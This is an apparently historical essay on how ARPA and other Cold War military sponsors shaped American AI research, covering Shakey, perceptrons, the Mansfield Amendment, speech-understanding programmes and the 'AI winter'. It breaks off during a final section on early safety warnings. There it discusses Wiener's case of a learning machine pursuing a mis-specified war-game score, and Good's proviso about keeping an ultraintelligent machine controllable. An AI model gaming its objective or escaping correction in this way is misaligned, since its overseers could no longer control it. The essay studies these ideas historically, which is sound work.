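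Little in this work was specific to reconnaissance. A scout has to deal with rough ground, poor light and enemies trying to destroy it, and Shakey faced none of these. The proposal's military purpose could explain the choice of a mobile robot that could see, but so could the researchers' wish to test vision, planning and movement in a single machine. Between 1966 and 1972 the project did not produce a robot scout, but it did produce planning and route-finding methods that outlasted Shakey.

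Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), who helped run later AI programmes at the agency, claim a stronger influence for it in *DARPA's Impact on AI*. They argue that specialists in vision, language or planning usually keep to their own subjects, so it takes an outside sponsor to make them build complete systems. Their earliest example is Shakey, which did need a rich sponsor, but the idea for it came from SRI. The promise of reconnaissance uses later hurt SRI, whose programme drew heavy criticism once ARPA began to expect military results.

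### The fear of Soviet cybernetics

While ARPA was setting up IPTO, some American officials became convinced that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in cybernetics, a neighbouring field. Norbert Wiener had given the field its name in 1948, and it studies control and communication in animals and machines. Under Stalin, the Soviet press attacked it as a pseudo-science. After his death, Soviet scientists revived it and used its name to protect many kinds of work that the old ideology had suppressed, including genetics. *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), by the historian Slava Gerovitch, describes what happened next.

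In October 1961 Soviet enthusiasts published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, a book about how computers could run industry and plan the economy. They hoped to link regional computer centres into one national system. The Communist Party's new programme also praised cybernetics. The CIA set up a special branch to study the threat. On 15 October 1962 John Ford, who led the agency's work on cybernetics, was briefing Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other officials at the home of the Secretary of Defense when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted the talk.

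Ford wrote to the White House that the communist countries had a programme to win the Cold War through cybernetics, while the United States had "neither a program, nor a philosophy" for it. During the Cuban missile crisis, the presidential aide Arthur Schlesinger warned that self-teaching computers might be managing whole Soviet industries by 1970. If Americans kept neglecting cybernetics, he wrote, "we are finished". A Hungarian émigré writer later predicted public alarm over a "computer-gap" and a "programmer-gap".

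President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the two countries. Wiesner had given McCarthy and Minsky their first room and programmers at MIT. His panel included John Pierce, who would soon chair the ALPAC committee on machine translation, and the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow thought that Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than the similar work American corporations were already doing, and that nobody had found a good use for all the economic data the Soviets were collecting.

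Simon, who also took part, recalled in his memoirs that a frightening verdict would have brought American AI "all the funding it could possibly use" for years, but that the panel called the CIA's document a fairy story. Memoirists tend to flatter themselves, and Simon's account appeared almost thirty years later. But Arrow's scepticism is recorded in a letter from November 1962, so at least one panel member held this view at the time.

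The CIA continued its warnings in *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR* (1964), concluding that Soviet work on both the theory and the hardware of AI was about as advanced as American work and would probably progress at least as fast. Its analysts relied chiefly on openly published Soviet literature. They described a 1962 Moscow conference where about 1,000 specialists argued over whether a machine could think, and they took the unusual freedom of such debates as proof of how much the regime valued the research. They also expected Soviet engineers to be able to build the equipment once the theories were ready.

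Some of this may have been fair to the theorists, who included Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the century's great mathematicians, but the judgment on equipment was badly wrong. The Moscow institute created to design the national economic network got its first computer in 1967 and had to put it in a local high school because it had no building of its own. In 1968 all of Lithuania had nine computers. When Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant. According to Gerovitch, the analysts mistook enthusiasts' hopes for government policy while Soviet officials were quietly stalling the project.

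The dates count against a direct link between the scare and the funding of American AI, although Baltic Worlds notes that the field received a very large boost from 1963 and that Licklider was close to Wiesner and two members of the panel. ARPA received its command-and-control assignment in June 1961, two months before a CIA warning that Gerovitch quotes and more than a year before Ford's briefing. Licklider took up his post in the same month as the briefing, but he had already published his plans for interactive computing. He said in an interview published by the Computer History Museum (2016) that he had gone to Washington to promote them. The panel stopped meeting after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation, and it never started a crash programme.

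The scare over Soviet cybernetics may have affected the field's vocabulary more than its budget. Gerovitch thinks it made the word "cybernetics" sound communist, after Wiener's refusal to do military work had already made it suspect. Heinz von Foerster, a leading American cybernetician, said of the funding agencies, "It was not suppressed, but they neglected it." Research on brain-like machines had close ties to cybernetics, so exaggerating Soviet strength may have hurt American work similar to what the CIA feared.

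### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, developed the perceptron, a famous American example of a brain-like machine, with Navy funding. In July 1958 the Navy demonstrated it to reporters as a program on an IBM 704. The computer received cards marked on the left or right side, and after about fifty attempts it could tell them apart. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

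The gap between the demonstration and the forecast was even wider than at IBM's Russian translation show four years earlier. But the perceptron did learn to recognize "left" without being given a definition, whereas linguists had written every rule of the translation program by hand.

In its simplest form, a perceptron adds up the strengths of the connections from all its active inputs and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold, otherwise "no". Training changes the strengths only when the output is wrong, raising the strength of every active connection after a wrong "no" and lowering it after a wrong "yes".

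For example, a machine with two light sensors might have to answer "yes" to marks on the left and "no" to marks on the right. Both sensors start with a strength of zero, and the machine answers "yes" only if the strengths of the lit sensors add up to more than zero. A card that lights the left sensor gives a total of zero, so the machine wrongly answers "no". The training procedure then raises the left sensor's strength to one. The same card now produces a "yes", while a card that lights the right sensor still produces a "no". Rosenblatt and others proved that if some set of strengths gives the right answer to every training example, this procedure will find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

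The word "if" matters here, because for some tasks no such set exists. Suppose that the same machine must answer "yes" when exactly one of its two sensors is lit. Call the strengths *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The task sets four conditions:

- only the left sensor lit, answer "yes": *a* > *t*
- only the right sensor lit, answer "yes": *b* > *t*
- neither lit, answer "no": 0 ≤ *t*
- both lit, answer "no": *a* + *b* ≤ *t*

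Adding the first two gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, so *a* + *b* is greater than *t*. That contradicts the last condition, so training can't find values that satisfy all the conditions.

Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved much more general results in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). Rosenblatt's machines had a layer of units between the sensors and the output, but usually only the final connections changed with training. Minsky and Papert asked what such a machine could do if each middle unit was connected to only some of the points in a picture. They showed that the machine cannot tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even unless at least one unit is connected to every point. They also showed that if each unit is connected to only a small, fixed number of points, the machine cannot tell whether a figure is all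 in one piece once the picture is large enough.

A network that can also adjust its middle layer avoids many of these limits. For the two-sensor task, one middle unit could detect "at least one lit" and another "both lit", and the network would output "yes" when the first was on and the second off. Researchers in the 1960s had no good general method for training such layers. Minsky and Papert expected the extension to many layers to be "sterile", though they presented this as an intuition for others to test. The intuition was wrong, since today's leading AI systems are networks with many trained layers.

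### Did ARPA decide against neural networks?

By 1969 symbolic AI had most of the money, though this doesn't prove that ARPA caused the decline of the rival approach, neural networks. All four AI grants in Licklider's first round supported mainly symbolic research. Because IPTO's budget was far larger than the Navy's, its choice determined which side could afford the best computers and train the most students. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in 1996 that the symbolic school's growing resources and authority also shaped how people read *Perceptrons*. The book's theorems about certain machines became the accepted reason for giving up on neural networks altogether.

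But it is hard to find a military preference behind the choice. Licklider was not hostile to neural networks. He had given detailed criticism on the manuscript of Donald Hebb's *The Organization of Behavior*, the 1949 book that inspired much of the early work on learning in networks, and in 1957 he had recommended exploring "self-organizing automata" along with AI. Minsky had written his doctoral dissertation on neural nets. The Navy and the Air Force had also supported Minsky's early work, so the two camps had begun with similar sponsors. The simplest explanation for the first grants is that Licklider backed able people he knew, and by 1962 those people were writing symbolic programs.

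ARPA did fund neural-network researchers at SRI. Nilsson led a group named for learning machines when he wrote the Shakey proposal, and the proposal's foreword cited recent advances in adaptive pattern recognition and learning systems. A few years later the same laboratory was known for STRIPS, a symbolic planner. ARPA's support may have encouraged the change, but the robot also had to plan several steps ahead, which no perceptron of the time could do.

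The Soviet Union offers another, weaker comparison. According to the CIA's 1964 report, Soviet researchers put much emphasis on brain modelling and also studied self-teaching systems. Neural networks did not become dominant there either, although the shortage of computers would be enough to explain that. ARPA's money probably made the decline of neural networks in America steeper and longer than it would otherwise have been. But researchers also lacked the training method they needed, and without it Rosenblatt would soon have met the same problem even with more money.

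### Diverted, steered or indulged

The historians' argument about AI follows an older one about physics. Paul Forman claimed in 1987 that military money had turned American physicists towards techniques and devices useful to the armed forces, while they went on believing that they chose their own problems. Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 that Forman was assuming there was a truer physics for them to abandon. Kevles held that physics is what physicists do, and that nobody can say what they would have done without the Cold War.

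Kevles's objection is strong for AI, which barely existed before the military paid for it. The only earlier statement of the field's goal is the Dartmouth proposal, and the laboratories of the 1960s were still pursuing that goal. The perceptron's history supports Forman's argument better, because a real alternative lost ground while its rival received far more money. But the shift went in the opposite direction from the one he described in physics. ARPA's money favoured programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, even though pattern recognition had obvious military uses, such as finding targets in aerial photographs.

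Paul Edwards argues in *The Closed World* (1996) that military problems shaped the ideas themselves. In his account, AI under ARPA became part of a hopeless effort to enclose the United States in "an impenetrable bubble of high technology", and Licklider's vision of interactive computing came from concerns with command and control. Kita's research supports this account of Licklider. The phrase "man-computer symbiosis" came out of discussions in an Air Force advisory committee, and the Air Force was the main funder of Licklider's famous paper on it. But Licklider developed his vision in opposition to the fully automatic command system that the Pentagon's advisers hoped for. Edwards's case is weaker for the AI laboratories. Newell and Simon's programs came from a theory of human problem solving, and Shakey's designers solved the problem of pushing blocks between rooms.

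Other critics focus less on the field's ideas than on whom it served. In Haigh's summary of *Artificial Whiteness* (2020), Yarden Katz regards the changes in AI's methods as distractions from its unbroken service to militarism, American imperialism and capitalism. Jonnie Penn complains more narrowly, in a dissertation, that "good old-fashioned AI", a fond and common nickname for symbolic AI, makes its history look apolitical. Penn is right that the military connection was central, since the field could not have reached its size in the 1960s without the Pentagon.

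Katz's claim requires evidence that AI researchers served the military as well as took its money, and there is little from the 1960s. Shakey was never used for reconnaissance. McCarthy, whose parents had raised him as a communist, visited the Soviet Union five times in that decade while ARPA was funding his laboratory. Simon helped discredit claims of a Soviet threat that could have brought his field more money. Katz could answer that researchers served the military simply by lending it prestige and training people for it. That may be true, but it would be equally true of almost any university department with a Pentagon grant, so we learn little from it about AI in particular.

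Haigh takes nearly the opposite view. He is inclined to see the founders as "brilliant boondogglers who diverted a few buckets of money" from heavy Cold War spending to pursue their own obsessions. Minsky's laboratory fits the description. Minsky claimed that Defense Department money did less intellectual harm than money from the Commerce or Education Department would have. But "diverted" suggests that the sponsor didn't know where its money was going. In fact, its own officials arranged for researchers to have this freedom. Ruina had deliberately set up IPTO for basic research, and Licklider told researchers to follow their own problems and wrote milestones for those who didn't bother to write their own.

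Philip Agre, who did his graduate work in AI at MIT, was closer to the truth when he wrote that if the field was a servant of the military, it had a "wildly indulgent master". Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, also treats the freedom ARPA gave researchers as its essential contribution, and concludes that the struggle with the Soviets was good for AI. Agre's description is also compatible with ARPA favouring some researchers over others. When Minsky had two projects to choose between, he could fund both, while Engelbart lost most of a year because of Licklider's enthusiasm for time-sharing, and Rosenblatt's approach had no comparable patron.

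National-security framing made ARPA's open-ended funding possible, but whether it lasted depended on Ruina, Licklider and the successors they trusted. When Congress and later directors began asking what the military was getting for its money, researchers had no other sponsor of the same size to turn to.

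## When research had to show military use, 1969 to the late 1980s

In the 1970s most of the leading American AI researchers kept their laboratories and their main sponsor, but the sponsor began asking what the military would get for its money. Comparing their work before and after this change is an unusually good way to test whether ARPA had left researchers free in the 1960s. If it had, the new terms should have changed their work. The terms should have made little difference if, as Katz maintains, the researchers had been serving military goals all along.

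### A law meant to limit the military

The new terms are usually traced to Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate. During the Vietnam War, many Americans worried that the Pentagon had too much power over university science, and Mansfield wanted civilian agencies to pay for more of it. The Mansfield Amendment, Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, was approved on 19 November 1969. It barred the Defense Department from using money authorised by that act for any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

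This strict wording lasted less than a year. In section 204 of *Public Law 91-441* (1970), approved on 7 October, Congress asked only for a "potential relationship" to a military function and let the Secretary of Defense judge whether one existed. Section 205 added that NSF should provide a larger share of the government's support for basic research. Congress wrote the softer rule into permanent law in 1988, according to the U.S. Code (2011). Secondary accounts often confuse these dates. Communications of the ACM, for example, puts the law in 1973 and describes it as a restriction on ARPA, but the 1969 text names no agency.

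Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, to find out how the Pentagon had applied his amendment. According to GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, the department reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects, and the Army, Navy and Air Force disqualified 434 of them. The Navy gave up a 14-year study of preventing tooth decay through diet, partly because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. The Air Force dropped 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects and a study of whistling swans, which might collide with aircraft. The disqualified projects accounted for $8.8 million, about 2% of that year's basic research funds, although many would probably have received more money in later years.

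Nobody had defined a "direct and apparent" relationship, so reviewers disagreed widely. In astronomy, one Air Force team rejected 88 projects, but a senior official reinstated 73 of them. Officials told GAO that almost any project could pass review with "the proper phrases".

ARPA did not disqualify any projects. Its director required each project to have at least one military application, and its managers wrote the statements of relevance, sometimes with help from the contractors. GAO thought ARPA had interpreted the law more broadly than the armed services had. It questioned, among others, a $9.6 million project at two universities to build computer tools for behavioural scientists, which seemed to GAO more suitable for NSF.

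The director also told Congress that ARPA had begun steering its projects towards defence in late 1967, two years before the law. By that account, the amendment mainly made the agency put each project's military purpose in writing. The National Research Council attributes a swift decline in some military support for basic research to the amendment, which fits the Air Force's nuclear physicists much better than AI. However, GAO could count only the projects that officials rejected, and some researchers may have stopped proposing work they expected to fail the test.

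Mansfield had hoped the amendment would reduce the military's influence over universities, but researchers who kept their Pentagon money now had to tie their work more closely to military needs.

### A thousand words in a quiet room

Lawrence Roberts became head of IPTO in 1969 and turned its support for AI into a formal programme with its own budget line. IPTO now had to defend AI separately to the Pentagon and Congress, where some members asked why the military was paying for research on chess and checkers. Funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not fall much, but IPTO wanted more reports and more tangible results.

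Roberts's most ambitious project was Speech Understanding Research, which began in 1971. He wanted a computer that could follow continuous speech from anyone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A National Academy of Sciences committee advised against it. Its chairman, John Pierce, had led the ALPAC review of machine translation. According to Roberts, Pierce said that a computer could never understand human speech.

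Roberts went ahead, but his advisers, among them Newell and Licklider, cut the goal to a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A limited number of people would speak to the system in a quiet room, on a restricted subject, and within five years it was to misunderstand fewer than 10% of their sentences. Roberts committed $3 million a year and intended to fund another five years after that. The main groups were at Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation, and BBN, Licklider's old company.

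These terms were much stricter than those of Project MAC, which had few specific objectives. But AI researchers had helped set the targets, and the tasks had little to do with war. BBN's system answered questions about a travel budget, such as the price of a flight to Chicago. The sponsor had changed how it would judge the work more than it had changed the research questions.

The word "understanding" in the project's name reflected a theory about how to recognise speech. People run their words together, and different speakers pronounce the same word differently, so the sound alone is often ambiguous. Paxton (1977) explains in *A Framework For Speech Understanding* that the project's systems were to make up for this ambiguity by drawing heavily on grammar, meaning and context. Carnegie Mellon built two systems that did this in very different ways.

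Hearsay-II divided the job of understanding speech among separate programs that shared a common record, called a blackboard. One program might post a guess that a stretch of sound was "Chicago". A second, which contained the grammar, could then post a guess that the word before it was "to". A third would compare the earlier sound with "to" and raise or lower the rating of that guess. The system could start from whichever part of the sentence was clearest and work outwards.

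Harpy's designers put almost everything into a single network before anyone spoke, including every sentence the system would accept, broken down into its possible sounds. Suppose a tiny version accepts only "list papers by Newell", "list papers by Simon" and "list trips to Boston". After "list", it has to compare the next sounds with just two words, "papers" and "trips". Harpy followed several paths through the network at once, scored each against the recording, and dropped any that fell too far behind the best. Keeping several paths helped when a cough or a mumble briefly made the wrong word look better, but Harpy could not recover the right path once it had dropped it.

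### The disputed examination

Harpy did best of the speech systems. According to *Speech understanding systems* (1977), a summary by the project's steering committee, it handled a 1,000-word vocabulary from five speakers and got 91% of sentences right. BBN's system understood about half of its test sentences, and nobody tested the one that SRI and the System Development Corporation built together.

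Harpy had met the goal as written. But the project had begun before the details of the test were settled, and some researchers and DARPA managers concluded that the project had failed.

The difficulty of a task with a 1,000-word vocabulary also depends on the grammar, which limits what a speaker can say. With 10 possible words at each point, there are 100,000 different five-word sentences; with 30, there are 24.3 million. A designer could therefore raise a system's score just by narrowing its grammar. BBN had chosen a fairly general grammar, so its score could not be compared directly with Harpy's. Neither score measured how well the system would handle a speaker who ignored its grammar.

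DARPA ended the programme in 1976 without paying for the second five years. Licklider later said that the project "met its main objectives, but that wasn't enough to save it", because it had not produced a conspicuously good device to show people. He also thought it had been too early to push for a working system. Mark Stefik, an AI researcher, reported in 1985 that some observers had concluded more broadly that imposing short-term milestones on an immature field was dangerous.

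The milestones were only partly to blame. Without them, nobody would have known how much better Harpy was than its rivals. But the researchers had agreed to be tested without agreeing on what the tests would be, which let a sponsor that had lost patience interpret the results as it liked. Vague goals had protected AI research in the 1960s. Speech researchers gave up that protection when they accepted milestones, and they lost their funding even though one group had arguably met them.

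### Yearly scores and the rise of statistics

After DARPA returned to speech research in 1984, it ran yearly tests with the National Bureau of Standards, under rules that its managers and the researchers agreed on beforehand. AI systems had been scored before. According to Nilsson (2010), the first question-answering system with published performance figures was LUNAR, which BBN built for NASA to answer questions about moon rocks. It handled 78% of the questions geologists asked it at a conference in 1971. LUNAR's sponsor was civilian, so an interest in measured results did not have to come from the military. DARPA added a regular comparison of many groups on the same material, which attracted participants it was not funding, including AT&T and Cambridge University.

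The methods that did well in these comparisons were mostly statistical. In 1970s Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker had already tried recognising speech with hidden Markov models, which treat the sounds as visible evidence of an unseen sequence of words or speech units. Such a system looks for the words that make this product as large as possible:

(probability of the words) × (probability of these sounds, given the words)

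Suppose a navy clerk says something that could be "four ships" or "four chips". The sound fits "chips" slightly better, with a probability of 0.5 against 0.4, but "four ships" is 20 times as common in the navy's past messages. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.4 × 20 for "ships" and 0.5 × 1 for "chips", a ratio of 16 to 1, so the system chooses "ships". It gets both kinds of probability from recordings and text, without a hand-written rule for choosing between the words.

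The Bakers' program, DRAGON, was the predecessor of Harpy. A later account quoted by the National Research Council describes their approach as "way out of step with the mainstream" of AI at Carnegie Mellon, because it included no knowledge of English grammar. The underlying theory came from outside AI, and two mathematicians credited with introducing it, L.E. Baum and J.A. Eagon, worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit whose study had led to IPTO. When DARPA dropped speech research in 1976, companies continued the statistical approach. The Bakers had moved to IBM, where their program needed about an hour to decode one sentence.

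Shared data and yearly scores suited this approach well. Designers can improve a statistical system by giving it more recordings, instead of writing more rules by hand as a rule-based system requires. A common score also made it hard for researchers to dismiss a method because it looked unintelligent, and it gave laboratories that cared about grammar and meaning a reason to prefer a program that ignored both if it scored higher.

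If the evaluations also narrowed research, as the National Research Council suspects, the field most likely lost work on grammar and meaning. Researchers began to bring both back in the 1990s to improve statistical systems, and they might have done so sooner if a weak score had mattered less. But that is hard to show, and computers of the 1980s might have been too slow to combine grammar and meaning with statistical methods anyway. The evidence that the tests changed researchers' methods is much stronger than the evidence that this hurt the field.

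### Lighthill and the American Study Group

In these years British AI came under attack from a civilian sponsor, the Science Research Council, which funded university science. The council asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to survey the field. According to Communications of the ACM, the council wanted grounds to withdraw funding from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre.

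Lighthill approved of practical automation for industry and of using computers to study the brain. He objected to trying to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence, and he was especially critical of robotics. He credited the successes of AI programs to older disciplines. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) was a "paper symposium" in which the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, Michie and two others commented on his survey.

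Some of the doubts about AI had a sound technical basis. Theorists were finding that for many of the field's standard problems, including planning and game playing, nobody knew a method that stayed fast as the problems grew. A program that could arrange a few blocks might therefore be useless in a warehouse. This would have troubled civilian sponsors as well as military ones.

Accounts differ on how Lighthill's report affected the United States. The National Research Council recounts that the Defense Department reacted by setting up a panel, the American Study Group, to assess DARPA's work on AI. The panel included leading AI researchers, but it raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI in particular, and towards what the sociologist James Fleck calls "mission-oriented direct research". But Saul Amarel, a prominent American AI researcher,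 said Lighthill's report "didn't affect this country".

Amarel may well be right about the Lighthill report itself. ARPA had started asking for military relevance in 1967 and IPTO had tightened its reporting after 1969, so American officials were already asking for results before Lighthill wrote. At most, he gave them a respectable argument and an occasion for a review. The British case also shows that civilian sponsors could be impatient. The council objected to the science at Edinburgh, so a better account of its usefulness to the army would not have made the work there any safer.

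### Heilmeier's questions

The panel's findings went to George Heilmeier, an engineer who oversaw electronics and computing research at the Pentagon and ran DARPA from late 1974 to the end of 1977. He had developed liquid-crystal displays at RCA and left when the company moved too slowly on them. In an interview for DARPA (2007), he recalled that some universities felt entitled to DARPA's money. One visitor told him, "It's your job just to get the money to us", and said he should not ask questions or expect accountability for results.

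Heilmeier read and commented on every order that released DARPA's money, though some earlier directors had stopped reading them. He also drew up a standard list of questions that became known as his catechism. Researchers had to explain without jargon what they were trying to do, how people did it at the time, what was new in their approach and why it might work. They had to state the risks, the cost, the time needed and the project's "midterm and final exams". He also asked, if they succeeded completely, "what difference does it make to national security?"

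Most of these questions could be asked about research in any field. Only one concerned the military, and Heilmeier's answer to it appears in the six priorities he took to the Secretary of Defense. They included aircraft that radar could hardly detect, better ways of finding submarines, and lasers in space. Computing appeared mainly as "adaptive" command and control, meaning systems that would adjust to the commander rather than the reverse. Licklider had wanted something similar in 1960, but a laboratory now had to say how its work would help build such a system, and by when.

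Researchers began to feel boxed in by DARPA, and the National Research Council agrees that "to a certain extent they were". Minsky had the most to lose because his laboratory had been among the freest. Skinner is kinder to Heilmeier, describing him as a brilliant if controversial tactician who worked effectively with the leaders of AI and defended their field to the Pentagon. The two views are compatible, since a director who could explain AI to generals may have saved budgets that a more indulgent one would have lost, but he also chose what the money was for.

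Heilmeier could not remember how many projects had survived his questions. He thought it better to ask how many had changed because of them, but gave no number for that either. The shift of funding away from robotics, the end of the speech programme during his tenure and the demand for final exams all suggest that more than a few projects changed.

The new terms changed what many researchers of the 1960s did, so by the test set out at the start of this section, they really had been free before. But some of the change would have come anyway. The chemistry program DENDRAL dates from 1965, so AI researchers had turned to practical problems before anyone at ARPA demanded it. Businesses also wanted practical work. At the end of the 1970s, John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon built an expert system called XCON for the Digital Equipment Corporation. It worked out which parts a customer's computer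 needed.

### A winter for a few laboratories

In his column for Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh argues that money and confidence in AI did not generally collapse during these years, although many accounts call them the first "AI winter". A University of New Hampshire lecture, for instance, dates the winter from 1967 to 1977 and lists DARPA's cuts, the speech project, Mansfield and Lighthill as its causes.

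Haigh's best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had around 3,500, or one in eleven ACM members. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so AI was attracting a rising share of computer scientists. Haigh also finds that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books over the decade.

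Neither figure measures funding. Joining an interest group costs little, and somebody who wants to read about AI may have no grant to work on it. SIGART could therefore have grown while the laboratories that depended on DARPA contracts struggled. Haigh accepts this, and suggests that the story of a winter spread because people from those few laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Even at those laboratories, the National Research Council found that the conditions attached to the money changed more than the amount. "Winter" fairly describes what happened to robotics at SRI or to speech research after 1976, but not the field as a whole, whose membership nearly tripled in five years.

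Federal funding for AI grew quickly in the 1980s and continued to shift towards applications. Excluding Strategic Computing, the large programme that DARPA announced in 1983, annual funding rose from $57 million in 1984 to $159 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council. The share spent on applied research rose from 22% to 46% over the same period. Funding for basic research still almost doubled, from $44 million to $86 million. Civilian agencies' share of that basic research funding rose from 27% to 41%, a late and partial version of the shift Congress had asked for in 1970.

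## Which dangers were studied during the Cold War

The agencies that paid for AI had good reasons to fear machines. A faulty warning computer could report a Soviet attack that had never begun, and a nuclear bomb could go off in a plane crash. Defence money went into preventing both. A few scientists worried about a different danger, a machine that works exactly as built but pursues the wrong goal. This is now considered part of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and cannot be corrected. The scientists' warnings appeared in prominent places, but hardly anyone paid for research on the danger.

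### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, first objected to the people who would use his work. An engineer at an aircraft company had asked him for a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles. Wiener published his refusal as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He wrote that such missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that he would publish nothing more that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". That January he cancelled a talk at a symposium on calculating machines because the military had funded it, according to Strand in *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*.

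Thirteen years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example was a program that played checkers at IBM. It rated possible moves by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. Periodically it reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the ones it had won. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer, who could no longer foresee how it would play even though he had supplied all the factors.

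Wiener thought that learning machines might well come to control the launch of nuclear weapons. They would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. People would write the rules for winning those games. If the rules did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything else, including national survival.

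Suppose a machine recommends whichever action scores highest in a war game that awards one point for every enemy missile destroyed and deducts five for every friendly city lost. A surprise attack that destroys 900 missiles and loses 60 cities scores 600 points (900 − 300), while keeping the peace scores zero, so the machine recommends the attack. If the deduction is 20 points per city, the same attack scores −300 and the machine recommends peace. The machine works correctly in both cases, but its recommendation depends on a number that someone had to guess beforehand.

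An off switch would not necessarily help, because people would still have to find out in time that they should use it. Wiener compared the operators of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no information about where their limbs are, so they fall over. He therefore wanted the operators to be sure, before starting the machine, that "the purpose put into the machine" matched their real purpose.

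Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were either its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from those by the programmer's rules.

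Samuel was right that his program had no will of its own, but Wiener's argument did not require machines to have one. The genies in Wiener's fables are dangerous because they do exactly what they are told. The attack in the war game is also a subsidiary intention, derived correctly from rules that a person wrote. Samuel never changed his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), he described Wiener's later worries as an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged them "largely unjustified". He also pointed out that in 1952 Wiener had expected computers to remain far less complex than the brain, and so had seen little danger in them.

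### Good's proviso and Weizenbaum's objections

The British mathematician I.J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because designing machines is one of those activities, each machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, according to flyingpenguin's blog post about the paper, *Good 1964*.

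Readers now remember the paper for that condition, but Good was not calling for caution. The paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine," and most of the rest is a theory of how the brain works, intended to help build one.

Good had ties to the defence establishment when he wrote the paper. From 1962 to 1964 he was a consultant to a division of the Institute for Defense Analyses, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. The institute had done the study behind IPTO. He finished his first draft there in April 1963 and thanked one of its staff for the typing. There is no sign that the institute commissioned the paper.

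Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, quarreled more openly with the Pentagon. He was disturbed by people's reactions to ELIZA, his well-known program that imitated a psychotherapist. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argued that there are tasks computers should not do even if they can. McCarthy reviewed it harshly. Weizenbaum replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) that he saw no limit to how intelligent a computer might become. But he argued that because a computer learns about the world without growing up as a person, its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs. He thought a machine therapist would teach patients to see themselves as objects.

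Weizenbaum also attacked ARPA's speech project of the early 1970s, whose test tasks had included questions about a travel budget. He called the Defense Department "on the whole bad" and wrote that the project's chief sponsor saw it as "a long step toward a fully automated battlefield". He added that the government would use speech recognition to eavesdrop on people, and cited newspaper reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was already sorting telegrams by computer.

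Warnings about these dangers do not appear to have been suppressed. He wrote all this as a professor in what The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* describes as a Pentagon-funded department, and he stayed at MIT. Wiener had published in *Science*, one of the most widely read scientific journals. The general press also covered the fear that machines would overwhelm their makers, for instance in the *Fortune* feature *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964).

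Wiener's argument and Good's proviso appear to have been neglected. Nobody seems to have turned either into a funded research programme, and the people best placed to do so either disagreed, like Samuel, or had other interests. About half a century passed before a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer proposed a Cambridge centre to study risks that might cause human extinction. The announcement, CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, begins with Good's paper.

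### Missiles that existed only on screens

Defence agencies paid far more attention to the failure of a critical system. The best-documented cases come from NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Its computers combined reports from satellites and radars and sent the results to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD's software contractors included the System Development Corporation, which had programmed SAGE.

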